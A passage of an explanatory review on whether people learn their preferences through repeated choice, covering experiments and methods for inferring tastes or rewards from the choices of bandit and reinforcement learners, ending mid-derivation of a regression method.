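If people work out what they want by choosing, their choices should become more consistent with practice. *Preference uncertainty, preference learning, and paired comparison experiments* (Kingsley and Brown, 2010) reports that they do, and that people get better at telling options apart as they compare more of them. An earlier working paper, *Preference Uncertainty, Preference Refinement and Paired Comparison Choice Experiments* (Kingsley, 2006), analyzes similar data in detail, from an experiment in which 327 students at Colorado State University each made 155 hypothetical choices. The options were four private goods (including a $15 restaurant meal and a $500 flight voucher), six public goods (including a wildlife refuge and easier campus parking) and sums of money from $1 to $700.

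Kingsley assumes that each item has a fixed average value, and that on each occasion a person acts on a random draw from around that average. The spread of the draws at the *j*-th choice is

spread = a + b/j.

If *b* is positive, the person's choices become less random with practice. For public goods the estimates were *a* = 370 and *b* = 334, so the spread fell from $704 at the first choice to $403 at the tenth and $372 at the last. For private goods it fell from $508 to $234 and then $205. Kingsley chose the formula because other estimates had suggested that the spread falls and then levels off, but the exact timing depends partly on the formula. The model keeps the averages fixed, so it can represent learning as a reduction in error but not as a change of taste.

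After the 155 choices, the computer repeated some of them without telling the students. It repeated all 3,688 choices that it had flagged as inconsistent. For example, a student might prefer the voucher to some concert tickets and the tickets to the meal, but then take the meal over the voucher. Students switched 61% of the inconsistent choices but only 9% of the 3,270 consistent choices that the computer repeated for comparison.

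This looks like people correcting early mistakes as they learn, but random slips would have much the same effect. Kingsley cites simulations suggesting that about 72% of flagged choices really are inconsistent with the person's underlying ranking. If people follow that ranking 91% of the time on a retest, slips alone would lead them to switch about 0.72 × 0.91 + 0.28 × 0.09 = 68% of the flagged choices, more than they actually switched. The narrowing spread is therefore better evidence of learning than the retest, although students may just have been getting used to the task. Practice does not always help. In an earlier study by Savage and Waldman, which Kingsley mentions, answers to a web survey became more random as it went on, probably from fatigue or boredom.

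Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, studied how preferences settle in an area new to everyone by paying 84 students to listen to unpleasant noises. The noises varied in loudness, length and the number of points a student earned for enduring them. Some students began by reading descriptions of the noises, and others also heard them. Two more groups began by choosing between noises, one with easy choices and the other with difficult trade-offs. Everyone then made 45 choices, listening to the noise they picked each time, and finally divided 100 points among the ten noises to show how much they liked each one.

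Hoeffler and Ariely counted a violation whenever a student chose a noise that the student later rated below the alternative. Among students who had first heard the noises without choosing, violations fell from 35% of choices in the first block of nine to 21% in the last. But none of the planned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference in total violations, so the experiment does not establish which kind of first experience works best. Students who had begun with easy choices were significantly more confident in their later choices than those who had begun with hard ones, but not significantly more consistent overall. Asking these students how sure they were would therefore have revealed little about how settled their preferences were.

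In another of their studies, 39 students made 12 choices, each among three microwave ovens, and then rated all the ovens. Violations fell from 60% in the first half to 49% in the second. A student choosing at random would miss the oven they later rated highest about 67% of the time, so these students began close to chance and were still not very far from it by the end. In a third study, of 182 students, making a choice left people somewhat more definite about how much features such as price mattered. But those students were answering on behalf of the average student, so the result is little evidence about their own tastes.

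A weakness of the measure of violations is that it treats the final ratings as the standard. If a student's tastes wandered aimlessly, the choices made just before the ratings would still match them better than earlier choices, so violations would fall even though the student's tastes hadn't settled. Choosing something may also make a person prefer it, a possibility that *Does choice change preferences?* traces to several theories in psychology. If so, experiments with repeated choices may partly create the steadiness they measure.

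### What people never get round to trying

Steady choices are weak evidence that a person has learned what they like, because someone who has settled on the second-best lunch place also chooses steadily. Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2019), in *Preference Discovery*, measured how much people leave undiscovered, using an online game in which 646 players bought bread and ten fictional fruits over 10 or 20 rounds. Bread was always available and worth 65 points a unit, while each fruit had a fixed value between 50 and 80, unknown to the player. Players saw a starting guess at each fruit's value, which could be wrong by up to 25 points in some games and 49 in others, and buying one unit revealed the true value. They could buy only three or six units a round, so trying a fruit meant giving up something else. At the end, they exchanged their points for money.

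Among players with 20 rounds, 50% tried every fruit and 58% tried every fruit that was better than bread. With 10 rounds, the figures were 16% and 26%. Most players stopped trying new fruits before the game ended, and in the longer version three-quarters bought nothing new in the last five rounds. About a third of all players finished the game having tried every fruit that looked better than bread but not every fruit that was actually better. Their experience gave them no obvious reason to try anything else.

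The players' beliefs also became too pessimistic. Suppose two fruits are each worth 70, and the player initially guesses 85 for the first and 55 for the second. The player tries the first, because it looks better than bread, and learns that it is worth 70. The second looks worse than bread, so the player doesn't try it and still thinks it is worth 55. The two errors cancelled out at the start, but the player has corrected only the overestimate. In the game, the average error over all the goods went from almost zero to about −2 points after 20 rounds, and players undervalued the goods they had still not tried by about 15 points. An observer who assumed that the players knew their tastes when they made their final choices would also undervalue those goods.

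Players lost little from the mistake in this game, still earning about 95% of the maximum in the twentieth round. Delaney and colleagues expect worse losses with houses, jobs and life partners, which are harder to sample one unit at a time. About half of the 1,252 people who signed up did not finish, but most of those had made no choices, probably because of server problems. The bigger limitation is that the researchers assigned the values, to keep satiation and existing tastes out of the experiment. The game can therefore show how people search for fixed values, but not whether real tastes are fixed in this way.

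Germany's university admissions system can make a student several offers over time. Grenet, He and Kübler (2022), in *Preference Discovery in University Admissions*, found that students accept early offers more often than later ones, although the early offers are no more desirable and do not force a quick decision. Students who already knew their ranking would have no reason to care which offer came first. But if learning about a university takes effort, it makes sense for students to start with one that has offered them a place, and they may come to favour it as a result. Survey answers also fit this explanation.

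Rosmer (2024), in *A Comment on "Preference Discovery in University Admissions"*, reproduced the main results from the study's data. This makes a mistake in the analysis less likely, but does not show what explains the results. The students may also be learning mostly facts about courses and cities while their tastes stay the same. Whether or not their tastes change, an observer who sees only the accepted offer would draw conclusions about their preferences that partly reflect the order in which the offers arrived.

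### Points on a screen and tastes of one's own

The fruit game resembles the bandit tasks that psychologists use to study how people learn. The options usually pay points, and the researchers look for a learning rule that would explain the participants' choices. Four ideas come up often:

- *Directed exploration* favours little-known options, as the bonus for rarely tried options does.
- *Random exploration* does not favour them, like the random picks in ε-greedy.
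- *Win-stay-lose-shift* means repeating a choice that paid well and switching after one that paid badly.
- *Forgetting* means giving less weight to older payoffs, or losing track of them.

These rules produce different patterns of choice. Directed exploration should be more common when many rounds remain, because players have more time to use what they learn. Delaney and colleagues found some evidence of this, as each additional round remaining made players 1.7 percentage points more likely to pass over the purchase that looked best at the time. But players with 20 rounds tried fewer fruits in the first round than players with 10, the opposite of what we would expect from careful planning. Players' choices also showed plenty of randomness. In 21% of choices, they bought a fruit they had tried before when they knew a better one was available, though the difference was usually less than 10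 points. The game provides little evidence about the other two rules. A single purchase revealed a fruit's exact value, so players had no lucky or unlucky payoffs to react to, and the screen displayed every known value, so they had nothing to forget.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations* that the experimenter sets the payoffs in the usual human bandit task. Participants know that they want points and have to learn only which option earns them. A person discovering a taste has to judge an experience that comes without a score, and having the experience may affect how much they enjoy the next one. A learning rule that fits choices made for points may therefore fail for food or films. The great advantage of set payoffs is that the researcher knows the right answer and can measure how far people are from it, which is not possible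 with a person's taste in comics.

Liu and colleagues studied people's own tastes by asking online workers to read 50 comics and rate their enjoyment of each from 1 to 9. The comics came from five series, each in a different genre. One group of 40 people read the genres in rotation, while another group of 38 read ten comics from one genre, then ten from the next, and so on. Both groups read the same comics, and the session took less than 30 minutes. If enjoyment depended only on fixed tastes and the comic, the two groups' average ratings should have been about the same.

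People who read the comics in rotation rated three of the five genres higher on average than people who read them in blocks. The difference was 0.57 points for liberal political cartoons (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.84), 0.45 for conservative cartoons, and 0.29 for family comics. The office and gag comics showed no clear difference. People who read comics every day preferred the blocks and everyone else preferred the rotation, but each of these subgroups had only 16 to 23 people.

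Liu and colleagues describe this as preferences evolving, which is accurate if a preference means how much a person enjoys the next comic. But the result does not show that the reward parameters θ changed. People may tire of political cartoons after seeing ten in a row, even if their tastes stay fixed. The blocked sequence also showed each genre at a different point in the session, so boredom with rating could affect some genres more than others. The result is still evidence against the assumption in standard bandit models that an option's average payoff does not depend on how often someone has chosen it.

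A further 74 people chose the genre of each comic themselves, which made them real bandit learners with real tastes. In an exploratory comparison, Liu and colleagues found that these people enjoyed their comics only about 0.06 points more, on average, than the people who read in rotation. They may have been trying out genres, or liked several about equally. Liu and colleagues also report that the group least satisfied with its comics was the worst at remembering how it had rated them. Forgetting is probably a greater problem outside the laboratory, where people have no screen to remind them what they thought.

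### Values that depend on a suggested number

*Tom Sawyer and the construction of value* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2005) reports cases in which people could not tell whether an experience was good or bad, even after trying it. These cases challenge an assumption behind most of the studies so far, that people can at least say how much they enjoyed something.

In 2003, the same three researchers had published the better-known result that people name higher prices after considering a high number than after considering a low one. In one of their experiments, participants considered a payment of either 10 or 50 cents, then said how much they would have to be paid to listen to annoying sounds. If the suggested number helps determine the price, participants may have had no price in mind beforehand.

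The effect has held up only in part. The research blog Data Colada discusses a replication of this experiment in which the two groups' valuations differed by about 29%, roughly half the original effect. In *Replicating anchoring effects*, Collins quotes a study by Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis that found only very weak effects for common market goods. This is roughly what one would expect if people have formed preferences about familiar goods but have to improvise when they value something unfamiliar, such as listening to a noise.

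Participants in the noise experiment may also have taken the suggested payment as a hint about how bad the sound would be. If so, they would have been learning reasonably from poor evidence. This explanation is harder to believe when the number comes from a person's own social security number, as in the consumer goods version that Collins describes. However, the later study found little effect for those goods.

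It is also unclear how long preferences formed on the spot last. *Asymmetric dominance and the stability of constructed preferences* cites one report of such preferences lasting for years and another of them fading within minutes. An observer who asked again the next day might find that the preference had lasted or that it was gone.

### Which case each finding supports

None of these experiments directly tested unknown, changing and unformed preferences against one another, so we can only say which case fits each result best.

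| Finding | Best-supported case | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Shifting choices between kidney patients (*Moral Change or Noise?*) | None clearly; changing or unformed for the least stable group | Slips and fatigue |
| More consistent paired choices (Kingsley) | Unknown | Getting used to the task |
| Fewer violations with noises and microwaves (Hoeffler and Ariely) | Unformed | Tastes that drift towards the final ratings |
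| Untried fruits (Delaney and colleagues) | Unknown, because the researchers fixed the values | None within the game, but real tastes may differ |
| Early university offers (Grenet and colleagues) | Unknown | Learning facts about universities |
| Enjoyment that depends on the order of comics (Liu and colleagues) | Changing, in a broad sense | Satiation with fixed tastes |
| Prices that follow a suggested number (Data Colada) | Unformed, mainly for unfamiliar experiences | Treating the number as a hint |

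## Inferring tastes from the choices of someone still trying things out

Liu and colleagues had their readers' ratings, and Delaney and colleagues had set the value of every fruit, but outside the laboratory an observer usually sees what people choose and not how much they enjoy it. For example, a restaurant's till records that a customer ordered the curry, but not that she left half of it.

Chan and colleagues call the task of inferring tastes from such a record the *inverse bandit* problem. The person faces a bandit whose reward parameters θ determine each arm's average reward. In round *t* she picks an arm a_t and experiences a reward r_t. She doesn't know θ, but she has a learning rule H, which gives the probability of each next choice given her past choices and rewards. The observer knows H and sees her choices but not her rewards, and has to infer θ.

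### A likelihood with the rewards missing

If the observer could see the rewards too, the probability of the whole record would be

P(choices, rewards | θ) = Π_t H(a_t | a_1, r_1, …, a_{t−1}, r_{t−1}) · P(r_t | a_t, θ).

Only the last factor contains θ. A learner can't consult her true tastes when she chooses, so they affect her choices only through the rewards she has already experienced. Her choices are therefore evidence about those rewards, which are in turn evidence about her tastes.

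Since the observer can't see the rewards, it has to add up the probabilities of all the reward histories that might lie behind the choices:

P(choices | θ) = Σ_{r_1,…,r_T} Π_t H(a_t | a_1, r_1, …, a_{t−1}, r_{t−1}) · P(r_t | a_t, θ).

The standard likelihood has a separate factor for each choice. Here the reward r_1 affects every later choice, so the choices are not independent even for a known θ, and the sum over possible histories does not split into separate factors. The sum also grows quickly with the number of choices. If each of thirty lunches was either good or bad, there are more than a billion possible histories. For simple learning rules, the observer only needs to track how many good and bad experiences each arm has given. For other rules, it can sample plausible histories at random.

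### One new dish

Suppose a customer's usual dish pleases her half the time, and both she and the observer know this. The restaurant adds a new dish, which pleases her with an unknown probability *p*. Both start with a uniform prior, treating every value of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely. She orders the new dish once and then the old one five times. How confident should the observer be that the old dish pleases her more often?

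An observer who assumes noisy optimality might suppose that she orders the better dish 95% of the time, and start with even odds on which dish is better. Each of her five orders of the old dish multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.95/0.05 = 19, and her one order of the new dish divides them by 19. The final odds are 19⁴ to 1, or 130,321 to 1, in favour of the old dish.

Now suppose the observer models her as a greedy learner, who always orders the dish she estimates is more likely to please her and chooses the new dish if the two are tied. Her estimate for the new dish starts at 0.5, the same as for the old one, so she tries it. If she had liked it, her estimate would have risen to 2/3 and she would have ordered it again. She went back to the old dish, so the new one must have disappointed her, which lowered her estimate to 1/3. She then never orders it again, so she gets no new evidence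 that could raise her estimate.

The probability of the whole record is therefore 1 − *p*, the chance of a single disappointment. Multiplying the uniform prior by 1 − *p* gives a posterior density of 2(1 − *p*), which is a Beta(1,2) distribution. Three-quarters of the probability lies below 0.5, so the odds in favour of the old dish are 3 to 1.

The two observers differ because one counts the five later orders as five pieces of evidence and the other sees that they all follow from one bad meal. If *p* is 0.6, the learner has a 40% chance of ordering the old dish on the second day and the same chance on the third. If the two choices were independent, the chance of her ordering it on both days would be 16%. The actual chance is 40%, because if she orders it on the second day, she also orders it on the third. Another fifty orders of the old dish would leave the odds at 3 to 1.

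Occasional slips make almost no difference. Suppose the learner orders the dish she currently favours 95% of the time and the other dish 5% of the time. She might have liked the new dish and then ordered the old one five times by mistake, but this is so unlikely that the odds stay extremely close to 3 to 1. No learning rule could justify odds above 3 to 1 here, because the observer can't learn more about the new dish from her than she knows. She has eaten it only once, so unless she knew something about it beforehand, her evidence against it is at most one disappointing meal.

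Suppose she instead orders the new dish three times and then the old one three times. The observer who assumes noisy optimality returns to even odds. An observer who assumes she is a greedy learner concludes that the new dish pleased her once and then disappointed her twice. This observer puts the odds in favour of the old dish at 2.2 to 1 and expects the new dish to please her 40% of the time, up from 33% after the single trial. She took longer to give up the new dish, which suggests that it was a closer match for the old one.

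The more modest odds are also the right ones if she really is a greedy learner. A greedy learner abandons the new dish as soon as it has disappointed her more often than it has pleased her, which bad luck can easily cause. Even if the new dish would please her 60% of the time, she has a two-in-three chance of eventually giving it up for a dish that pleases her less.

### Five choices from a simulated learner

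Chan and colleagues tested how much modeling the learning matters. Their simulated people chose among four arms, each of which paid 1 or 0, and the observer started with a uniform prior over θ, the four payoff probabilities. After five choices, they measured the log of the probability density that the observer assigned to the true θ. The prior scores 0, so an observer who scored below 0 would have done better to ignore the choices.

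They simulated five learning rules. The ε-greedy learner and win-stay-lose-shift work as described earlier. In *Thompson sampling*, the person draws a plausible value for each arm from her current beliefs and picks the arm with the highest draw. The *upper credible limit* rule adds a bonus for uncertainty and some random noise. The *Gittins index* gives the best plan for someone who discounts later rewards.

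| Learning rule | Observer models the learning rule | Observer assumes noisy optimality |
|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | 0.49 | −0.23 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 0.95 | 0.13 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.02 | −0.23 |
| Upper credible limit | 0.03 | −0.30 |
| Gittins index | 0.94 | 0.20 |

The observer scored better for every rule when it modelled the learning. Without modelling the learning, it scored worse than the prior for three of the five rules, because it drew firm conclusions from choices that were mostly experiments.

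The rules also differ greatly in how much they reveal. Win-stay-lose-shift does well because each choice shows exactly how the last one turned out. A person using Thompson sampling chooses more randomly, and an observer learns almost nothing about θ from five of her choices, even if he knows her rule. Five choices from a simulated person who already knew θ, and picked the best arm apart from occasional random choices, gave a score of 1.55, well above that of any learner. An expert is therefore the better source when the record is short. A learner has the advantage of also trying the worse arms, but an observer needs more than five choices to benefit from this.

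These scores flatter the method somewhat. The observer in the middle column knew the learning rule exactly, and no real people took part.

### What the observer must know about the learner

Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider an observer who doesn't know the person's learning rule, only that she is a low-regret learner. They assume that each arm gives the same reward every time, which makes her task easier than in the examples so far. The observer can guess that her latest choice is the best arm. Someone who acted on these guesses would repeat her choices one round late, so with rewards between 0 and 1, their total regret would exceed hers by at most 1.

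This observer cannot find out how much worse the other arms are. Someone who eats at the same place every day from the start has no regret whether the other places are terrible or just as good. Their choices are the same in both cases, so observing more of them doesn't help.

The same researchers show that more is possible with a learner who follows the Boltzmann rule, using reward estimates that approach the truth over time. Suppose the observer knows β, which sets how strongly she favours better options. It can then compare how often she has chosen any two arms:

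estimated gap between arms i and j = (1/β) · log(n_i / n_j).

If β is 1, and 70% of her visits have been to one place and 20% to another, the estimated gap between them is log 3.5, or about 1.25. If her estimates improve quickly enough, the observer's average error shrinks towards zero. But this works because, with a constant β, she keeps going to the worse places at a steady rate, so her regret grows in proportion to time. The guarantee also weakens if she visits a place very rarely.

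People who do stop choosing badly may still reveal very little. Guo and colleagues give the example of a learner who picks arms at random for a period fixed in advance, then sticks with the one that has the best average. She might explore for about 100 of 1,000 rounds and still count as a low-regret learner. But neither the length of her exploration nor her choices during it depend on how good the arms are, so the observer learns which arm did best but not how close the others came.

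To reveal the gaps, the learner has to explore differently when the gaps are different. Good learners often do, since they need more trials to separate two similar arms than two very different ones. Under well-known rules, a learner tries an inferior arm about

n = c · log T / Δ²

times in *T* rounds, where Δ is the gap between that arm and the best one. It is tempting to count the choices and solve for Δ. The trouble is that *c* depends on the learning rule and can vary between arms. If the true *c* is four times what the observer assumes, the estimated gap will be half the true one. A longer record doesn't correct the error, because *n* and log T grow together. Counting is enough to rank the arms, but not to measure how far apart they are.

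### Measuring the gap when the learner gives up

Guo and colleagues prove a limit on how well any method can do. For any arm other than the best, and for any learning rule, they construct pairs of bandits that are hard to tell apart. On at least one bandit in each pair, the expected error in the arm's estimated average is at least

(1/16) · min(1, 1/√E[n]),

where E[n] is the expected number of times the learner tries the arm. (The result is for arms that pay 1 or 0, with averages between 1/4 and 3/4.) The reason is the same as in the restaurant. Even someone who saw all the rewards would have only *n* of them from which to estimate the average, and the observer has less to go on. To halve this minimum error, the learner has to try the arm four times as often.

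A learner who rarely tries bad options reveals little about them. With two arms, expected regret is Δ · E[n], where Δ is the gap between the arms' average rewards and n is the number of times the learner tries the worse arm. The observer's minimum error is therefore proportional to √(Δ/regret). The most efficient learners try an inferior arm only about log T times in T choices. Halving the minimum error for such a learner requires four times the log T, which means going from a thousand choices to a trillion.

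The researchers then give methods that come close to this limit for two learning rules. Both rules use a margin of uncertainty around each arm's average,

margin = √(2 log T / n),

which shrinks as the learner tries the arm more often. The observer has to know the rule, including the formula for the margin. It also has to know the average reward of the best arm, because choices depend only on differences in reward. Without that number it can still estimate the gaps.

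One of the rules is *successive elimination*. The learner tries all the remaining arms in turn and drops an arm for good when its average falls behind the leader's by at least twice the margin. Because the difference was still smaller than that just before the drop, the observer can use twice the margin at the last try as an estimate of the gap. In a record of 10,000 choices, a learner who drops an arm after 200 tries has a margin of about 0.30, so the estimated gap is about 0.61. For an arm dropped after 800 tries, the estimate would be about 0.30. The observer needs only the number of tries because the learner's exact rule for dropping arms is known.

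The other rule is *upper confidence bound*, which uses the margin as its bonus for rarely tried arms. The learner may come back to an inferior arm many times, so the observer looks for the last time she tried it before returning to her favourite. Around this switch, average plus bonus was almost the same for both arms, so their averages differed by about as much as their bonuses. Suppose by then she had tried the inferior arm 100 times and her favourite 6,000 times. The bonuses are 0.43 and 0.06, so the gap is about 0.37.

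Guo and colleagues prove that the error for both rules is within a logarithmic factor of the minimum. They also ran simulations with two arms, with average rewards of 1 and 0.5, and records of 500 to 5,000 choices. The squared error fell almost exactly in inverse proportion to the learner's regret. With four arms, the worst arm was the hardest to estimate, because the learner had tried it least.

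Another test used 20 procedures for charging batteries, with battery lifetimes based on laboratory data and physical simulations. A program following the upper confidence bound rule searched for the procedure that made batteries last longest, and the observer used the program's choices to estimate how long batteries would last under the other procedures. The method suits this task because engineers can look up the rule their software follows.

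A restaurant can't do that with its customers. Some of the requirements are less strict than they seem. An observer that knows the form of the rule but not the size of the margin can still recover the gaps up to a common factor, so it can tell that one dish is twice as far behind the favourite as another. But it needs the right form, and both of these rules are deterministic apart from ties, while people's choices are partly random. Guo and colleagues leave randomised learners to future work.

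### Recovering beliefs instead of true rewards

To predict the customer's next order, the observer needs to know her current beliefs about the dishes, which may be wrong. In *Inverse Contextual Bandits*, Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2021) try to recover both the person's beliefs and the true rewards. In their setting, the options change each round, and the person learns how much weight to give each feature of an option. The main application is liver transplants, where doctors decide which patient on a waiting list should receive an organ.

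The method starts from a guess about the true weights and the doctors' initial beliefs. It samples rewards that would make the observed choices plausible, works out how the doctors would have updated their beliefs after each reward, and uses the results to improve the guess, repeating these steps many times. In effect, it approximates the sum over hidden rewards by sampling the histories that fit best. This version assumes that the doctors update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Another version assumes only that beliefs change smoothly, but it does not estimate the true weights.

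Hüyük and colleagues tested the method on simulated decision-makers choosing among real patients. For a greedy learner, the method's error in estimating beliefs was 0.120, compared with 0.248 for standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. Its error in estimating the true weights was 0.141, compared with 0.266. For a simulated decision-maker who learned the weights and then partly forgot them, the two methods' errors in estimating the true weights were nearly the same, at 0.246 and 0.251.

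The method also did better, at 0.121 against 0.252, when the decision-maker knew the true weights from the start. The standard method's main assumption is correct in that case, so something other than modelling learning must explain the difference. Chance may explain part of it, because there were only five runs and the standard method's results varied widely between them.

The researchers then applied the version with smoothly changing beliefs to American transplant records from 1995 to 2020. They found that two blood measurements, creatinine and a clotting test called INR, became much more important during the 2000s. This fits the introduction in 2002 of a score for the severity of liver disease that gives both a lot of weight. Their importance fell towards the end of the decade, as more patients received exceptions from the score, and rose again after a cap on exceptions in 2015. The method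 was not given information about any of these events, so the match is encouraging. But doctors may have been following new rules without changing their minds about which patients would benefit most, and Hüyük and colleagues say they do not claim that their method identifies anyone's real intentions.

Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, give up on the true rewards and aim only at the learner's current beliefs. They argue that, without further information, these are all that the choices of someone still learning can reveal about rewards. Their learner chooses at random, with probabilities that depend on what she believes:

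q_a = v((μ_a − κ) / σ_a).

Here μ_a is her current estimate of arm *a*'s average reward, and σ_a is her uncertainty about it. The function *v* is a curve that rises from 0 to 1, such as the cumulative normal distribution, and κ is a threshold shared by all arms that makes the probabilities add up to 1. She chooses an arm more often if she thinks it is good. If she rates an arm below the threshold, she also chooses it more often when she is unsure about it. The rule approximates Thompson sampling.

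An observer who knows the probabilities can run the formula backwards. Applying the inverse of *v* gives z_a = v⁻¹(q_a), and therefore

μ_a = z_a σ_a + κ.

The observer doesn't know κ, but it is the same for every arm and cancels out when one estimate is subtracted from another. The gap she believes in, between her most-chosen arm *f* and arm *a*, is

z_f σ_f − z_a σ_a.

It can also calculate σ without observing her rewards. In the model, her prior beliefs and the noise in the rewards are normally distributed, so her uncertainty depends on how often she has tried each arm, not on the rewards she received.

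Suppose the newcomer currently has a 70% chance of choosing the Thai restaurant and a 30% chance of choosing the Indian one. With *v* as the cumulative normal distribution, the *z* values are 0.52 and −0.52. If she has been to the Thai place 8 times and the Indian one 3 times, and both the prior variance and the noise variance are 1, her uncertainties are 1/3 and 1/2. She therefore believes the Thai place is better by about 0.44. If she still had the same 70% and 30% chances after 35 and 15 visits, her uncertainties would be 1/6 and 1/4, and the gap would be only 0.22. After that many visits, she would choose the Thai place more than 70% of the time if she thought it was much better.

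The calculation becomes unreliable as she stops exploring. An error of one percentage point changes *z* by 0.03 when it is from 30% to 31%, but by 0.80 when it is from 0.1% to 1.1%. Once she goes to the Thai place almost every day, her behaviour would look nearly the same whether she thought the Indian one was slightly worse or much worse.

Petriconi and colleagues therefore use only rounds in which the learner chooses an arm other than her usual one and the probabilities of both arms are above a threshold. A higher threshold makes the estimates more reliable but leaves fewer rounds. Their guarantees cover the average error over all rounds, counting excluded rounds as zero. This average can fall just because the learner has stopped exploring and there is nothing left to estimate. In one set of simulations with eight arms, it became very small because hardly any rounds passed the threshold,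 and the researchers warn against reading this as better inference.

The hardest requirement to meet is that the observer can estimate the choice probabilities. A single visit to the Indian place doesn't show whether its probability was 10% or 60%. Petriconi and colleagues give a guarantee for learners who choose in batches and update their beliefs only between them, which lets the observer count how often each arm is chosen within a batch. With four arms and 20,000 choices in total, their formula gives 95% confidence that every estimated probability is within about 9 percentage points of the true value if a batch has 500 choices, and within about 4 points if it has 2,000. That may suit a website that updates its software once a day. Our newcomer would need about two years of working lunches to fill one batch of 500, and she couldn't update her beliefs during that time.

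The researchers also tried estimating the probabilities from the last 20, 50 or 100 choices of a learner who constantly updates. The estimates generally improved as the learner settled down, but this is not guaranteed, because the probabilities may change over those choices.

The exact choice rule matters less. When the observer knew the choice probabilities but the learner was using Thompson sampling, the method still recovered her beliefs with moderate error. The method also requires knowing how uncertain the learner was at the start and how noisy the rewards are. In simulations where the observer set one arm's initial variance at between a quarter and four times its true value, the errors were largest in the early rounds and then generally shrank. Unfortunately, the early rounds are also when a learner explores most and her choices reveal most about her beliefs.

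## Learning from a learner in tasks with many steps

Choosing lunch is a single choice with a quick result, but driving home or playing a board game takes many choices, and the one that mattered may have come long before the result. In *Learning from a Learner*, Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019) imagine Bob, who speaks only French, watching his friend Alice learn a traditional Japanese game from her grandfather. Nobody can explain the game to Bob. The researchers ask whether he could work out the game's aim from the way Alice improves, and then play better than both Alice and her grandfather.

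Bob sees Alice's positions and moves but not her rewards. He wants to infer the true reward, whereas Petriconi and colleagues infer only what a learner currently believes. To do this, he must assume something about how one stage of Alice's play leads to the next.

### Running an improvement backwards

Jacq and colleagues assume *soft policy improvement*. Suppose the learner currently follows a policy π₁. She works out Q₁(s,a), the value of taking action *a* now and carrying on with π₁ afterwards. Her next policy is

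π₂(a|s) ∝ exp(Q₁(s,a)/α).

This is the Boltzmann rule with 1/α in place of β. But the usual Q_θ is the value of an action if she makes the best choices from the next step onwards, while Q₁ is its value if she keeps making her present mistakes. Q₁ also includes a bonus, weighted by α, for keeping her later choices varied.

Suppose a driver is new to a town. At the first junction, she can take the main road straight home or a side road to a second junction, where she chooses between a bridge and a tunnel. The main road is worth 1 to her, the bridge 2, and the side road and tunnel 0. α is 1, and later rewards count in full. She starts by choosing at random.

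At the second junction, Q₁ is 2 for the bridge and 0 for the tunnel, so under her next policy she takes the bridge 88% of the time. At the first junction, the main road is worth 1. Under π₁ she takes the bridge only half the time, so the side road is worth 1 on average, plus a variety bonus of 0.69, for a total of 1.69. Under her next policy she therefore takes the side road two-thirds of the time.

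An observer who knows both policies can reverse these steps. The logarithm of π₂ gives Q₁ in each state, up to an unknown constant for that state. The observer then removes the part of Q₁ that came from later steps, which leaves

r̄(s,a) = α log π₂(a|s) + αγ Σ_s′ T(s′|s,a) · KL(π₁(·|s′) ‖ π₂(·|s′)).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the policy changes in the next state, and is zero if it doesn't change there. At the second junction it is 0.43. The formula gives −1.10 for the main road, 0.03 for the side road, −0.13 for the bridge and −2.13 for the tunnel. These look nothing like the true rewards, but the totals for whole routes are more encouraging.

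| Route | True total | Recovered total |
|---|---|---|
| Main road | 1 | −1.10 |
| Side road and bridge | 2 | −0.10 |
| Side road and tunnel | 0 | −2.10 |

Every route's total is too low by 2.10, so the differences between routes are correct. An observer who mistook π₂ for the settled choices of someone with β = 1 would put the bridge route only 0.69 ahead of the main road, when the true gap is 1, because the observer would assume she judged the side road knowing she would take the bridge. The KL term corrects for this by crediting the side road with what she had been losing at the second junction.

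The recovered reward differs from the true one by what researchers call *shaping*:

r̄(s,a) = r(s,a) + f(s) − γ Σ_s′ T(s′|s,a) f(s′).

The function *f* adds a bonus for each state, and the step into that state subtracts the bonus in advance. Over a whole journey, these bonuses cancel except the one at the start, which is the same for every route. Jacq and colleagues prove that the two rewards have the same best policy.

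The guarantee holds only while the roads stay the same. Suppose the council extends the side road so that it goes straight home. The recovered rewards now give the side road 0.03 and the main road −1.10, although the driver would get 0 from the side road and 1 from the main road. If the reward depends only on the state and the result of each action is certain, the observer avoids this problem by separating out the shaping and recovering the reward up to a constant.

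### Working from recordings

The formula requires both policies, the transition rule, γ and α. Bob has only a record of moves, so the practical version of the method estimates each policy from a batch of behaviour. It then looks for one reward that explains all the improvements, with a different *f* for each improvement.

Jacq and colleagues tested both versions in a small grid. With exact policies, the learner scored 0.72 after one improvement, while a program trained on the recovered reward scored 5.68, the best possible. With batches of 1,000 steps and the wrong α, the program scored about 4.7 after observing two learners that used soft updates and had reached 4.2 and 3.6. Another learner used Q-learning, a standard method that updates estimates of Q one step at a time. It reached 3.99, and the program scored 3.65 after observing it, a difference well within the spread over ten runs.

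They also tested the method on simulated robots, scoring the learner's first observed policy as 0 and its last as 1. Programs trained on the recovered rewards scored between 1.40 and 1.54 on three of the robots. On a one-legged hopping robot the score was −0.99, worse than where the learner began. The robot often falls over early in training, and the researchers suspect that the method inferred that the learner wanted to lie on the ground. The high scores also need careful interpretation, because the researchers had stopped the learners early, which left room for improvement, and because a reward can train a good runner without matching the original reward.

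### Fitting the weights by regression

A learner's policy may get worse before it gets better, so Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, drop the requirement that every change be an improvement. Their learner adjusts her policy's settings, *w*, along the gradient, which is the direction that raises her expected reward fastest. A step in that direction can overshoot and lower her expected reward.

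They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with the reward parameters θ as the weights. The expected total reward is then the same weighted sum of the expected feature totals, and its gradient is also linear in θ. Let G_t be the table of how much each feature total rises when each setting rises slightly. The learner's step is

w_{t+1} − w_t = η_t G_t θ,

where η_t is her learning rate. The observer can calculate G_t from the policy and the environment, so finding θ is an ordinary regression:

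choose θ to minimise Σ_t ‖(w_{t+1} − w_t) − η_t G_t θ‖².

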